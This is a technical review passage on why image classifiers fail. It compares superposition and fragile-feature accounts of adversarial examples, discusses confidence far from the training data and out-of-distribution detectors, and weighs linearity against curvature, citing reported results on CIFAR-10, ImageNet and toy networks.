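*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2026) uses superposition to predict the perturbations themselves. In its toy task, each input contains some numbers for each of k classes, and the right answer is the class whose numbers have the largest sum. A linear network compresses the input into m dimensions and then computes k logits. Because the researchers set the rule, they can check whether a perturbation has changed the true class.

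Let E be the matrix that compresses the input, so that h = Ex, and let w_c be the weights that compute the logit of class c from h. A perturbation δ changes the gap between a target class t and a source class s by

(w_t − w_s) · Eδ

For a given length of δ, this is largest when δ points in the direction Eᵀ(w_t − w_s). The best attack therefore changes each input in proportion to how closely its direction in the layer matches the direction from the source class to the target class.

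In the three-feature example, the best attack from class 2 to class 1 changes the three inputs in the proportions 1, −1 and 1.41. The largest change is to the third input, which has nothing to do with either class. An attack of length 0.06 changes the inputs from 0.5, 0.6 and 0 to 0.53, 0.57 and 0.04. The network switches to class 1, although class 2 still has the most evidence. If the third feature had a dimension of its own, an attacker could reach the boundary only by making the evidence for the two classes equal.

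Stevinson and colleagues compared this prediction with attacks that projected gradient descent found. They measured the match by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors in the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones. The average similarity was 0.97 with 6 classes in 2 dimensions, 0.96 with 30 in 10, and 0.92 with 90 in 30. Random directions scored 0. A close match is expected because in a linear network the gradient of the gap between two logits is exactly the predicted direction. An attack that used only the network's outputs, not its gradients, scored 0.55 in the largest network.

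Experiments that changed the amount of overlap provide better evidence. When the layer had one dimension for every class, the network learned perpendicular directions, and none of 1,000 attacks succeeded at any size tested. Raising the number of classes per dimension from one to four reduced robust accuracy from 98.7% to 11.1% in a two-dimensional layer and from 92.0% to 33.5% in a five-dimensional one. (Robust accuracy counts every wrong answer after the perturbation, but an attack succeeds only if it also leaves the true class unchanged, so robust accuracy can be below 100% even when no attack succeeds.) When the researchers forced one class to stay perpendicular to the rest, attacks between the other classes did not change its inputs.

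They then trained vision transformers on CIFAR-10 with a narrow layer, or bottleneck, just before the logits, and attacked them with perturbations that changed each pixel by at most 2/255. For each successful attack, they recorded how strongly the perturbation pushed each class's logit up or down. In one attack that changed the prediction from truck to car, the perturbation also raised the logit for "ship" and lowered the logit for "horse". They correlated these changes with the overlaps between the class directions, leaving out the source and target classes.

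| Bottleneck dimensions | Correlation with the prediction | Accuracy on ordinary pictures | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.89 | 57.6% | 11.5% |
| 3 | 0.81 | 78.2% | 12.9% |
| 5 | 0.59 | 87.5% | 13.4% |
| 10 | 0.16 | 89.1% | 13.8% |

The correlation falls as the bottleneck widens, as predicted, and the same trend appeared in two other network designs and on three other image collections. The set-up partly explains this result. With a two-dimensional bottleneck, all ten logits depend on two numbers, so an attack that moves those numbers towards the target class will almost inevitably change the other classes' logits in the predicted pattern.

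The last column is harder to reconcile with the toy results. At ten dimensions, every class had room for its own direction, yet the attack still fooled about 85% of the pictures the network had classified correctly. At two dimensions it fooled about 80%. The overlap between classes helped to predict what the attacks looked like but not how often they worked. Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability, not that it is necessary. Here "sufficient" means that superposition can cause adversarial examples with no other fault present, not that it always does, as the evenly spaced example shows.

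Training can also create a bottleneck that the architecture doesn't have. When Stevinson and colleagues raised weight decay from 0.1 to 2.0 in a transformer with 384 dimensions, the number of dimensions needed to account for 95% of the variance fell from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79. Strong weight decay may therefore increase fragility by creating a bottleneck, but also reduce it by removing the leftover initial weights that Melamed and colleagues blame for fragility.

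### Why one picture fools several networks

Szegedy and colleagues found in 2013 that perturbations made for one network can fool another trained on different pictures. Ilyas and colleagues argue that this happens because both networks learn the same useful but fragile patterns from the data. To test this, they trained five network designs on the next-class pictures, which they had made by attacking a 50-layer network. The designs that learned most from these pictures were also fooled most often by ordinary attacks on the 50-layer network. Nakkiran's perturbations fit the same trend, since they hardly transferred and a new network learned almost nothing about the true classes from them.

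In the superposition account, attacks transfer when networks arrange their features in the same way. Rotating all the directions in a layer together doesn't change their inner products, so it doesn't change the best attack. Stevinson and colleagues varied how similar the arrangements were by changing which inputs tended to be active together in the toy task. For each kind of data, they trained ten networks and compared all 45 pairs.

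| Inputs active together in training | Similarity of arrangement between networks | Attacks that transferred |
|---|---|---|
| None, all independent | 0.17 to 0.18 | 5% |
| Pairs | 0.25 to 0.47 | 33% |
| Neighbours in a ring of classes | 0.80 to 0.92 | 98% |

With independent inputs, training could place the classes at almost any angle, so each network had its own weak directions. With the ring, nearly all the networks learned the same order.

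These results count against a simple version of the account of Ilyas and colleagues. All the networks in the toy task learned the same useful evidence, the sums for each class, but only 5% of attacks transferred when the inputs were independent. At least in this task, sharing useful features is not enough to make most attacks transfer. But the task contains no faint patterns that predict the class, so we can't use it to tell how much of the transfer between real image classifiers comes from such patterns. Real networks also don't always share the same arrangement of classes. When Stevinson and colleagues fine-tuned a transformer already trained on 14 million images, it reached nearly 100% accuracy on CIFAR-10, but its class directions came out in a different order each time. If the arrangement of classes were the main cause of transfer, attacks should transfer less well between networks like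 these.

### Where the two accounts conflict and where they fit together

The accounts differ on what makes a feature fragile. Ilyas and colleagues define fragility in terms of the feature and the data. Stevinson and colleagues argue that the same feature can be robust in one network and fragile in another, depending on whether its direction overlaps with the directions that determine the class. They also expect attacks to work partly through features unrelated to the target class, while Ilyas and colleagues expect the perturbation to contain evidence for that class.

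The next-class experiment is the strongest evidence on this point for the useful-patterns explanation. Gorton and Lewis suggest on theoretical grounds that superposition could also explain the result, because the perturbations would combine features that are useful elsewhere. But superposition fits the result less easily. In the three-feature example, half of the attack's squared length goes into the third input, which is unrelated to the target class in ordinary data, so a new network that learned from that part would learn something false.

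Even so, both mechanisms could operate in the same network and make each other worse. A network that also uses thousands of faint patterns has more features to fit into each layer, so they overlap more. Adversarial training would then reduce the overlap by making the network stop using the faint patterns. Both accounts also predict that making a network more robust lowers its accuracy, as in the fall from 95.3% to 90.8% on CIFAR-10. Ilyas and colleagues would attribute the loss to useful evidence that the network has stopped using, and Elhage and colleagues to features that it no longer has room to store.

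If overlap between features is the main cause of adversarial examples, a network wide enough to give every feature its own dimension should avoid most of them, as happened in the toy task. If the main cause is fragile patterns in the data, a wider network would still learn those patterns and still be easy to fool. The transformers with ten bottleneck dimensions were still easy to fool, which fits the second explanation, but their earlier layers may have held many more features than dimensions, so overlap could still be the cause. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would need to reduce overlap throughout an image classifier without changing which patterns it uses.

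## Far from the training data: rising confidence or a return to the average guess

Out-of-distribution inputs lie far from the training data, unlike adversarial examples, which lie close to ordinary pictures. Two well-known findings about out-of-distribution inputs seem to contradict each other. Hein and colleagues proved that scaling up almost any input drives a ReLU network's confidence towards 100%. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found that as inputs become less familiar, a network's output drifts towards the best guess it could make without seeing the input. With ten equally common classes, that guess is 10% for each.

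### Why scaling up an input raises confidence

Hein and colleagues proved that, for almost every input x, the probability of one class tends to 1 as every coordinate of x is multiplied by a growing number α. The theorem assumes that no two classes have the same slopes in any linear region, which means that no two rows of the matrix V are identical.

1. The points αx form a ray from the origin. A ReLU network has a finite number of on/off patterns, and the inputs that share a pattern form a convex set, so a ray that leaves such a set can never re-enter it. Beyond some value of α, the ray stays in one set for good.
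2. From there on, the logits are αVx + a. The gap between classes k and l is α(vₖ − vₗ)·x + aₖ − aₗ, where vₖ is the row of slopes for class k. If class k has the largest value of v·x, its lead over every other class grows in proportion to α. Ties occur only on a set of inputs with zero volume, because the rows differ.
3. Softmax gives class k a probability of 1 / (1 + the sum of exp(−gap) over the other classes). Every term in the sum tends to 0, so the probability tends to 1.

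The one-input network from the start of this reference behaves this way on the right. On the left, every unit is off, so both classes have a slope of zero, the condition fails, and confidence stays at 95%. Identical slopes occur wherever a whole hidden layer switches off, although Hein and colleagues consider them hardly imaginable in a normally trained network. Temperature scaling only delays the rise in confidence, because it divides a growing gap between the class scores by a fixed number.

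Hein and colleagues scaled up the pixel values of 10,000 images of random noise until the network was 99.9% confident. The median scaling factor was 1.5 for a network trained on MNIST digits, 8.1 for CIFAR-10, 9.9 for CIFAR-100 and 28.1 for SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers.

In radial basis function networks, by contrast, confidence falls far from the data. Let γ set how quickly their scores fade with distance, let K be the number of classes, and let A be the largest total difference between the weights of two classes. Hein and colleagues proved that every class probability is within ε of 1/K if the distance r to the nearest training example satisfies

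r² ≥ (1/γ) × log(A / log(1 + Kε))

With ten classes, γ = 1, A = 20 and ε = 0.01, a distance of 2.3 is enough to put every probability between 9% and 11%. A classifier can therefore be uncertain everywhere far from its data, but Goodfellow and colleagues found that networks of this type are hard to train.

### Confident answers within the pixel range

The theorem doesn't apply directly to pictures, because their pixel values can't exceed 1. A picture whose brightest value is 0.8, for example, can be scaled up by a factor of only 1.25. Hein and colleagues also clipped their enlarged noise images back into the allowed range, and each of the four networks still gave over 95% confidence on more than 98% of them. At a factor of 8.1, clipping sets about 88% of the colour values to their maximum, so the images are nearly white with scattered specks. The theorem doesn't explain these results, because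 clipping changes the direction of the input as well as its size, but they show that limiting pixel values does little to prevent high confidence.

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, had already found valid pictures that mean nothing to people but get confident labels. Their evolutionary algorithm made random changes to a set of pictures and kept the one with the highest probability for each class. In fewer than 50 rounds, it produced pictures for each digit that looked like television static but that a digit classifier labelled as that digit with at least 99.99% confidence.

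Static worked less well on AlexNet, the ImageNet classifier. After 20,000 rounds, the median confidence across the 1,000 classes was 21.6%, although 45 classes reached 99%. When the algorithm built pictures from regular patterns instead, the median reached 88.1% after 5,000 rounds. Many of these pictures repeated a distinctive detail of the class, such as red stitching on white for "baseball". Removing some of the copies often lowered the confidence a little, so each copy seems to add to the network's confidence even when the parts don't form an object.

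Nguyen and colleagues attribute their results to how a classifier divides input space. It assigns every possible input to some class, so each class covers a far larger region than its training examples occupy, and the classifier can be highly confident about an input deep inside that region. Because an algorithm searched for these pictures, they show that confident errors exist far from the data, but not that an unfamiliar picture will usually produce one.

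### Drift towards the best constant guess

Kang and colleagues studied unfamiliar inputs that nobody had optimised to fool the network. They define the best constant guess as the single output that minimises average training loss if the network must ignore its input. With cross-entropy loss, this is the proportion of each class in the training data. For a network that predicts a number and its uncertainty, it is the average value with a wide spread.

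They trained networks on eight datasets and tested them on altered or different data:

- CIFAR-10 pictures with added corruptions
- ImageNet classes drawn as sketches or in other artistic styles
- household objects shown in clip art, paintings and photographs instead of product pictures
- two sets of ImageNet classes with new subtypes
- skin images from other countries
- blurred faces
- product reviews by other customers

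Kang and colleagues measured how unfamiliar a test set was by training a simple classifier to tell its inputs from the training inputs. The score is the average probability that this classifier assigns to the correct answer on the test set. It is 0.5 if the two sets are indistinguishable and 1 if they are perfectly separable. Across the datasets, the neural network's outputs tended to be closer to the best constant guess when the score was higher.

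Kang and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in the score. A test set of only red cars would be easy to tell from the training set, yet a network trained on cars of all colours might handle it perfectly. The review data are also weak evidence for the drift, because the researchers kept only the unfamiliar reviews that the network got wrong, and networks tend to be less confident when they are wrong, even on familiar inputs.

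The proposed explanation for the return to the average guess is that the features in the later layers shrink. On familiar inputs, a layer's outputs mostly point in the few directions that the next layer's weights respond to strongly. Unfamiliar inputs produce outputs that point more in other directions, so each layer passes on less of the signal, and the reduction accumulates across layers. The biases, which don't depend on the input, then determine most of the final output.

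Suppose there are three equally common classes and the biases are zero. If the features add 8 to one logit and nothing to the others, confidence is 99.9%. If the features shrink to a quarter of their size, they add only 2, and confidence falls to 79%. If they vanish, each class gets a probability of 33%.

Kang and colleagues measured both parts of this mechanism. In digit classifiers given rotated digits and CIFAR-10 classifiers given noisy pictures, the signal in the later layers became smaller as the rotation or noise increased. When they replaced the signal in a late layer with zeros, the output was close to the best constant guess. In networks that also predict their own uncertainty, the predicted uncertainty grew, which rules out the simpler explanation that all outputs shrink towards zero.

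The drift toward the constant guess has exceptions. When Kang and colleagues attacked a digit classifier with the fast gradient sign method, the features grew in every layer and the outputs moved away from the constant guess. This is expected, because an attack pushes the input in directions to which the weights respond. In a network that estimates age from a face, predictions drifted toward the constant guess when the pictures were blurred, but moved away from it, toward higher ages, when the pictures contained scattered extreme pixels. The network may have learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles.

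The drift is also usually far from complete. The ordinary CIFAR-10 network of Hein and colleagues had an average confidence of 80% on house numbers and 95% on CIFAR-10 test pictures. Complete drift would have lowered its confidence on house numbers to 10%.

### Confidence as a detector of unfamiliar inputs

Even a partial drop in confidence helps separate familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) proposed flagging inputs with low confidence. It found that confidence tends to be lower on unfamiliar inputs and on mistakes than on correct answers, although networks seldom give unfamiliar inputs equal probabilities for all classes.

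The usual measure of a detector is its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random unfamiliar input as less familiar than a random familiar one. Guessing scores 50% and a perfect detector scores 100%. Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021) used AUROC in *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* to find out why confidence fails as a detector. They trained 18-layer networks on each of five image collections and used the other four as unfamiliar inputs.

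They compared two detectors. One measures how evenly softmax spreads the probability over the classes. The other doesn't use softmax and measures how common the input's last-layer features are among training inputs. If only the feature detector flags an unfamiliar input, the input's features are unusual but softmax is still confident, as in the theorem about scaling. If neither detector flags it, its features are probably similar to those of familiar inputs.

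| Training images | AUROC, softmax | AUROC, features | Shortfall of the feature detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 96.3% | 99.5% | 0.5 points |
| Fashion-MNIST clothing | 88.7% | 98.5% | 1.5 points |
| SVHN house numbers | 90.9% | 93.2% | 6.8 points |
| CIFAR-10 | 85.7% | 89.3% | 10.7 points |
| CIFAR-100 | 80.6% | 82.5% | 17.5 points |
| Average | 88.4% | 92.6% | 7.4 points |

Overlapping features account for an average loss of 7.4 points, and high softmax confidence in the wrong places accounts for 4.2. Pearce and colleagues conclude that overlap is the bigger problem, but on digits and clothing, softmax confidence accounts for the larger loss. The figure for overlap is also an upper limit, because it includes any loss caused by flaws in the feature detector.

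Networks pretrained on ImageNet scored much higher, averaging 99.5% with the softmax detector and almost 100% with the feature detector. Pearce and colleagues attribute this to richer features. But the tasks were also different, such as telling pictures of pets from satellite images, and may have been easier.

### Feature size and angle

Pearce and colleagues also explain why confidence depends on the way in which an input is unfamiliar. Apart from the bias, the logit of class i is the product of the feature vector's length, the length of that class's weight vector, and the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. The feature vector's length reflects how strongly the input activates features that the network learned for its task, and the cosine reflects how well the combination of those features matches the class.

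If the weight vectors have length 1 and point in evenly spaced directions, and the classes other than the best match are equally poor matches, confidence is approximately

1 / (1 + (K − 1) × exp(−s × (1/(K − 1) + c)))

Here K is the number of classes, s is the length of the feature vector, and c is its cosine with the best-matching class. The table shows some values for ten classes.

| Input | Feature length s | Cosine c | Confidence |
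|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 10 | 0.9 | 99.96% |
| Weaker features, same combination | 5 | 0.9 | 94.6% |
| Weaker features, unfamiliar combination | 5 | 0.45 | 64.8% |
| Stronger features, unfamiliar combination | 20 | 0.45 | 99.99% |

The last two rows show that the same formula can produce both of the opposed findings. A picture of unfamiliar things usually lowers both s and c, while multiplying an input by a large number raises s without improving the match. In plots with two inputs, magnifying a point is the most obvious way to move far from the data, so Pearce and colleagues argue that such plots are misleading about what happens with pictures.

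One test of whether a network responds mainly to task-related patterns used more than 100 million random black-and-white images of 9 × 9 pixels. The images that a digit classifier labelled most confidently contained rough traces of digits. Pearce and colleagues found that fixing the output weights in uneven arrangements made a network trained on three digits much worse at detecting pictures of clothing as unfamiliar, although its accuracy on the digits stayed at about 99.5%.

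### Can both findings be right?

Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, argue that each finding is right in its own setting. They say a network might drift towards a constant instead of diverging because softmax probabilities must stay between 0 and 1, normalisation layers limit the size of activations, and distant inputs in high dimensions leave little except the biases. They therefore claim divergence only for networks that predict unbounded numbers and have no normalisation.

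The evidence supports their conclusion that both findings hold, but not their account of when each one applies. Hein and colleagues proved their theorem for softmax classifiers. Softmax bounds the probabilities but not the logits, and the unbounded growth of the logits drives confidence to 1. Kang and colleagues also saw the drift toward the average guess in networks that predict unbounded numbers. High dimension isn't enough to prevent growth either, since in three of the four cases the noise images that reached 99.9% confidence when enlarged had 3,072 coordinates.

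Whether normalisation limits confidence far from the training data depends on its type. Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2024) point out in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* that layer normalisation, which rescales the activations of each input separately, keeps the logits bounded. Confidence then can't tend to 1, but it can still be extreme, since a logit gap of 14 between two classes gives more than 99.999%. Batch normalisation uses averages from the training data and doesn't necessarily bound the logits for a new input. Kang and colleagues found similar drift with layer normalisation, batch normalisation and neither, so the drift doesn't require normalisation.

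A better distinction is between changing an input's content and changing its size. Kang and colleagues' theory, for example, covers deep ReLU networks with no biases before the last layer, and inputs of length at most 1. Training gives these networks weights that respond strongly in very few directions, so most unfamiliar inputs produce small outputs. But without biases, multiplying the input by α also multiplies the output by α. If an unfamiliar input of length 1 gives a logit difference of 0.01, the network is almost evenly split between two classes. Scaled up 1,000 times, the same input gives a difference of 10 and a confidence of 99.995%. Both findings can therefore hold for the same network, and even for the same picture at different scales.

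Replacing ReLU with a smooth activation function doesn't remove the growth. Rocha and colleagues trained 15 small networks with GELU units to compute x² on a fixed interval, and the outputs of 14 kept growing beyond it on both sides. Transformers also use GELU, but they usually include layer normalisation, so the theorem's limit is a poor guide to how they behave.

### Training for low confidence away from the data

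A direct remedy is to train the network on unfamiliar inputs and penalise its confidence on them. Hein and colleagues used blurred noise and training pictures with shuffled pixels. In a stronger version, they first changed each noise image by up to 0.3 per pixel to make the network as confident as possible, then penalised its confidence on the result. The table gives the average confidence of their CIFAR-10 networks.

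| Inputs | Ordinary training | With noise | With worst-case noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 test pictures | 94.9% | 94.6% | 94.8% |
| Noise | 82.5% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Noise altered to raise confidence | 100% | 98.5% | 11.2% |
| House numbers | 80.0% | 32.7% | 26.3% |
| Classrooms | 73.8% | 73.5% | 74.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 76.4% | 76.1% | 76.4% |
| Adversarial examples | 100% | 100% | 63.3% |

The test error was between 8.4% and 8.9% for all three, so the training didn't harm accuracy. It corrected the overconfidence on noise and greatly reduced it on house numbers, but had no effect on photographs that resemble the training pictures. The theorem still applied, though after training with worst-case noise, the median scaling factor needed for 99.9% confidence rose from 8.1 to 45.3.

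Training on unrelated photographs or artificial mixtures can help with more realistic inputs. In *Optimal Transport-Induced Samples against Out-of-Distribution Overconfidence*, Tang, Du and colleagues (2026) turned training pictures into short codes, blended codes that pointed in very different directions, and turned the blends back into pictures. They trained a classifier to spread its probability evenly on these blends, and compared this with ordinary training and outlier exposure, which uses a separate collection of images. The table shows the average confidences for CIFAR-10 networks, with test errors in the last row.

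| Inputs | Ordinary training | Outlier exposure | Blended pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 84.2% | 55.8% | 13.2% |
| Classrooms | 77.2% | 68.6% | 30.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 86.0% | 80.9% | 64.8% |
| Test error on CIFAR-10 | 5.8% | 6.8% | 7.5% |

The blends reduced confidence most, but they also led to about 30% more errors than ordinary training in this test, although Tang and colleagues write that their method doesn't sacrifice accuracy. For a network trained on CIFAR-100, the method raised the error rate from 23.0% to 27.7% and also raised confidence on CIFAR-10 pictures, from 56% to 62%. Results also vary between studies. After training on worst-case noise, confidence on house numbers was 82% in Tang and colleagues' tests and 26% in those of Hein and colleagues.

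A network can also learn to recognise the particular examples it was trained on instead of unfamiliarity in general. Nguyen and colleagues gave their fooling images a class of their own and retrained the networks. For digits, the algorithm still found new images that the network classified with 99.99% confidence after 15 rounds of retraining. For ImageNet, the network's median confidence in new fooling images fell from 88.1% to 11.7%. But the retrained network also classified 45 of 70 recognisable pictures from the same kind of image generator as fooling images, so it had partly learned the generator's style.

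To deal with scaling, Rashid and colleagues added an extra class for unfamiliar inputs, whose logit depends on the squares of the features. As the features grow, this logit outgrows the others, and they proved that no ordinary class can reach a probability of 1 in the limit. By contrast, a drawing of a network trained with outlier exposure shows confidence falling just outside the data and rising again farther out. Their proof covers only very distant inputs, so they also trained the extra class on unrelated images to improve results on nearer ones.

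### How well current detectors work

A detector can also identify unfamiliar inputs without retraining the network. Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, combined temperature scaling with a small change to each picture that raises the network's confidence, which widened the gap in confidence between familiar and unfamiliar pictures. In their headline result, the share of unfamiliar pictures accepted by mistake fell from 34.7% to 4.3%, with the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar ones.

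No later detector has proved best in general. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) compared detectors on four image collections with convolutional networks and vision transformers. Simple scores based on softmax probabilities were best at catching ordinary mistakes. For unfamiliar pictures that resembled the training data, scores based on the top class's lead over the others worked best in convolutional networks. Scores based on the geometry of the features became more competitive as the pictures grew less similar to the training data. In transformers, the leading methods mostly measured how much of an input's features lies outside the main directions of the training features.

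The training recipe also affects which detector works best. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier cite a study by Krumpl and colleagues that tested 21 detectors on 56 versions of a 50-layer ImageNet network and found that none was best for every recipe. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier therefore tried to predict good detectors from eight measurements of how tightly a network's features cluster by class and how well they line up with its output weights. For a new network design, the predicted shortlist came 55 to 80% closer to the best possible detector than the strongest single detector did. But this comparison favours the shortlist because it counts only the shortlist's best detector, which a user couldn't identify without labelled unfamiliar inputs.

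### What to measure in a given network

To find out whether a network will become more or less confident as inputs become less familiar, one can track the length of its last-layer features and their cosine with the best-matching class's weight vector. If the features shrink or match every class poorly, the output should drift towards what the biases alone give, which one can find by setting the features to zero. If the features grow faster than the cosine falls, confidence will rise.

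The test has to use the kinds of change that will occur in practice. For a camera, these might be fog, a new type of object or a faulty sensor. Each needs its own test because one change can shrink the features while another enlarges them, as blur and pixel noise did in the age network. Multiplying pixel values by 1,000 would reveal little about any of these. If unfamiliar inputs have the same last-layer features as familiar ones, confidence will neither rise nor fall, and no detector that uses only those features can tell the two apart.

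## Whether the mapping is too straight or too bent where it fails

Close to ordinary pictures, the pocket account blames a mapping that bends sharply, while Goodfellow and colleagues blame one that is nearly straight. One equation covers both claims. Let z be the logit of the wrong class minus the logit of the right one, so that the network is wrong when z is above zero. For an input x and a perturbation δ,

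z(x + δ) = z(x) + δ · (slope of z at x) + remainder

If the linear account is right, the slope term alone is enough to move z past zero for a perturbation of typical size, and the remainder is small. If bending causes the error, the slope term produces little of the change in z, and the rest comes from the remainder.

In the one-input network from the start of this reference, z is above zero for inputs between 0.375 and 0.625, although the right answer there is A.

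| Start | Move | Change in z that the slope predicts | Actual change in z | Answer after the move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4 | 0 | 3.6 | B (wrong) |
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 2.4 | 2.4 | B (wrong) |
| 0.3 | 0.35 | 8.4 | 1.2 | A (right) |

At x = 0 the slope is zero, so the fast gradient sign method would not move the input, although the errors begin only 0.375 away. From 0.3, the slope exactly predicts the effect of a short move, but a longer move passes through the misclassified interval and out the other side. The same error can therefore fit either account, depending on where the attack starts and how far it goes.

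### Counting the regions along a line

Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019) tested the linear account directly in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*. Their algorithm finds every linear region that a straight line between two inputs passes through. In the first layer, each unit's sum changes at a constant rate along the line. If the sum is q at the start and r at the end, with opposite signs, it crosses zero at a fraction −q/(r − q) of the way along. The algorithm cuts the line at every crossing. Within each piece, the layer's output also follows a straight line, so the algorithm can repeat the calculation for the next layer.

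Researchers drew lines from MNIST and CIFAR-10 test images to versions altered by the fast gradient sign method, and compared them with lines in random directions. Each image and its adversarial version lay in different regions, with many more regions between them. For one bird image that was classified as a cat after the alteration, the adversarial line crossed 213 regions per unit of distance, compared with 129 in a random direction. In ordinary networks, the median ratio of adversarial to random crossings per unit of distance was 1.36 on MNIST and 1.78 on CIFAR-10.

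These results refute the strict version of the linear account, in which a picture and its adversarial version share a linear region. Sotoudeh and Thakur conclude that the results falsify the account's core assumption, but they acknowledge that the attack requires only a roughly constant slope. The slope can stay roughly constant along a line that crosses many regions. In a separate experiment on three CIFAR-10 networks, lines from a black image to a test picture crossed between 2,600 and 14,100 regions on average. Yet slopes measured at 92 to 223 evenly spaced points were usually enough to estimate each pixel's total effect along the line to within 5%.

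They therefore also compared the gradient at each picture with the gradients along the line to its adversarial version. The average difference was over 250%. This is better evidence of bending, but it measures change in the whole gradient, and only the part along the line affects the attack. If the gradient changes from (1, 0) to (1, 2.5), it has changed by 250%, but a move along the first coordinate still has exactly the predicted effect.

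### What repeated steps add

Projected gradient descent replaces the single step of the fast gradient sign method with many small ones, and measures the slope again after each:

x ← clip(x + α × sign(slope of the loss at x))

Here α is the step size, and "clip" keeps every pixel within ε of its original value and inside the valid range. The attack usually starts from a random point within the limit, and attackers often repeat it from several such points. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) describes runs from 100,000 random starting points around each example, and proposes that a network resistant to this attack should resist any attack that relies on slopes.

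In the one-input network, the attack never moves if it starts at x = 0, because the slope there is zero. With a limit of 0.4, a random start has a 19% chance of landing where the slope is not zero, and the steps then lead to an error. Ten random starts raise the chance of finding the error to 87%.

With two classes and perfectly straight logits, one full-size step would be the best attack, so any advantage from repeated steps is a rough measure of how much the logits bend. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, compared one-step and repeated-step attacks on an 18-layer CIFAR-10 network before and after they fine-tuned it on adversarial examples. The table gives accuracy under perturbations of up to four grey levels.

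| Attack | Ordinary network | After adversarial fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign method, one step | 38.0% | 61.0% |
| Projected gradient descent, 7 steps | 0.5% | 57.2% |
| Projected gradient descent, 20 steps | 0.2% | 56.9% |

The ordinary network classified about 95% of unaltered pictures correctly, so one straight step caused more than half of the attack's total reduction in accuracy. But the network classified more than a third of the pictures correctly after that step and incorrectly when the attack could change direction. After fine-tuning, extra steps reduced accuracy by only about four more percentage points, which suggests that the network had become straighter as well as more robust.

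### Penalising curvature

The logits of a ReLU network have no curvature inside a linear region, so Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured how much the gradient of the loss changes over a short but finite distance, which can cross several regions. By this measure, adversarial fine-tuning greatly reduced curvature on CIFAR-10 and SVHN.

To see why curvature might matter, suppose the loss has to rise by c before the answer changes. In a direction where the loss has slope g and curvature ν, an attacker reaches that point at the distance r for which

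g × r + ½ν × r² = c

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues proved upper and lower bounds on the shortest successful perturbation under this approximation. The bounds are equal if the gradient points in the direction of greatest curvature. With c = 1, the formula gives these distances.

| Slope g | Curvature ν | Distance to the error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.73 |
| 1 | 180 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.10 |
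| 10 | 10 | 0.095 |

An error at a distance of 0.10 can occur because the loss rises steeply in a straight line, or because it rises gently at first and then bends sharply upwards, so we can't tell from the distance alone whether the mapping is too straight or too bent.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues then tried to make networks robust by reducing curvature directly. They fine-tuned ordinary networks for 20 passes through the data, adding a penalty on how much the gradient changes over a short step. The training did not use the loss on adversarial examples. The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracies, with robust accuracy measured at eight grey levels.

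| Network and measure | Ordinary training | Curvature penalty | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 layers, ordinary accuracy | 94.9% | 81.2% | 79.4% |
| 18 layers, robust accuracy | 0.0% | 36.3% | 43.7% |
| Wide, 28 layers, ordinary accuracy | 94.6% | 83.1% | 87.3% |
| Wide, 28 layers, robust accuracy | 0.0% | 41.4% | 45.8% |

Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, used a related penalty. For each picture, they searched within the limit for the perturbation at which the loss differs most from its straight-line prediction. They penalised both that difference and the change that the slope predicts for the same perturbation. On ImageNet, with perturbations of up to four grey levels, robust accuracy was 47.0%, compared with 39.7% for adversarial training, and training took 7 hours instead of 36. On CIFAR-10, with up to eight grey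 levels, robust accuracy was 52.8%, compared with 49.8%. On ImageNet with up to 16 grey levels, it was about 6% for both methods.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues conclude that adversarially trained networks are robust because their curvature is lower. But both penalties act on the loss, which is curved even where the logits are perfectly straight. Suppose the right class leads by 5 and a perturbation lowers that lead in a straight line to −5. The loss rises from 0.007 to 5.007, but extrapolating from its initial slope gives only 0.074. By Qin and colleagues' measure, the loss departs from linearity by 4.9. If the logits were still straight but a tenth as steep, the lead would fall only to 4 and the departure would be 0.005, about a thousand times smaller.

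Penalising the curvature of the loss therefore also favours logits with gentler slopes. Qin and colleagues proved a version of this, showing that, apart from an approximation error, the slope term must be small when the departure from linearity is small. The success of these penalties fits the theory that steep slopes cause the mistakes almost as well as the theory that bending does.

### Gradient masking

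A bent surface can also hide errors from an attacker without removing them, which researchers call gradient masking or gradient obfuscation. The one-input network does this at x = 0, where the slope does not indicate the errors nearby. Real networks can develop the same fault when trained against a weak attack, because training then favors a loss surface on which that attack fails, even if worse perturbations exist.

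Qin and colleagues demonstrated this by adversarially training a wide 28-layer network on CIFAR-10 with different numbers of attack steps.

| Attack steps in training | Departure from linearity | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under a strong attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 10 | 84.4% | 0.0% |
| 2 | about 10 | 83.7% | 0.0% |
| 4 | about 0.1 | 87.7% | 45.9% |
| 16 | about 0.1 | 86.8% | 46.1% |

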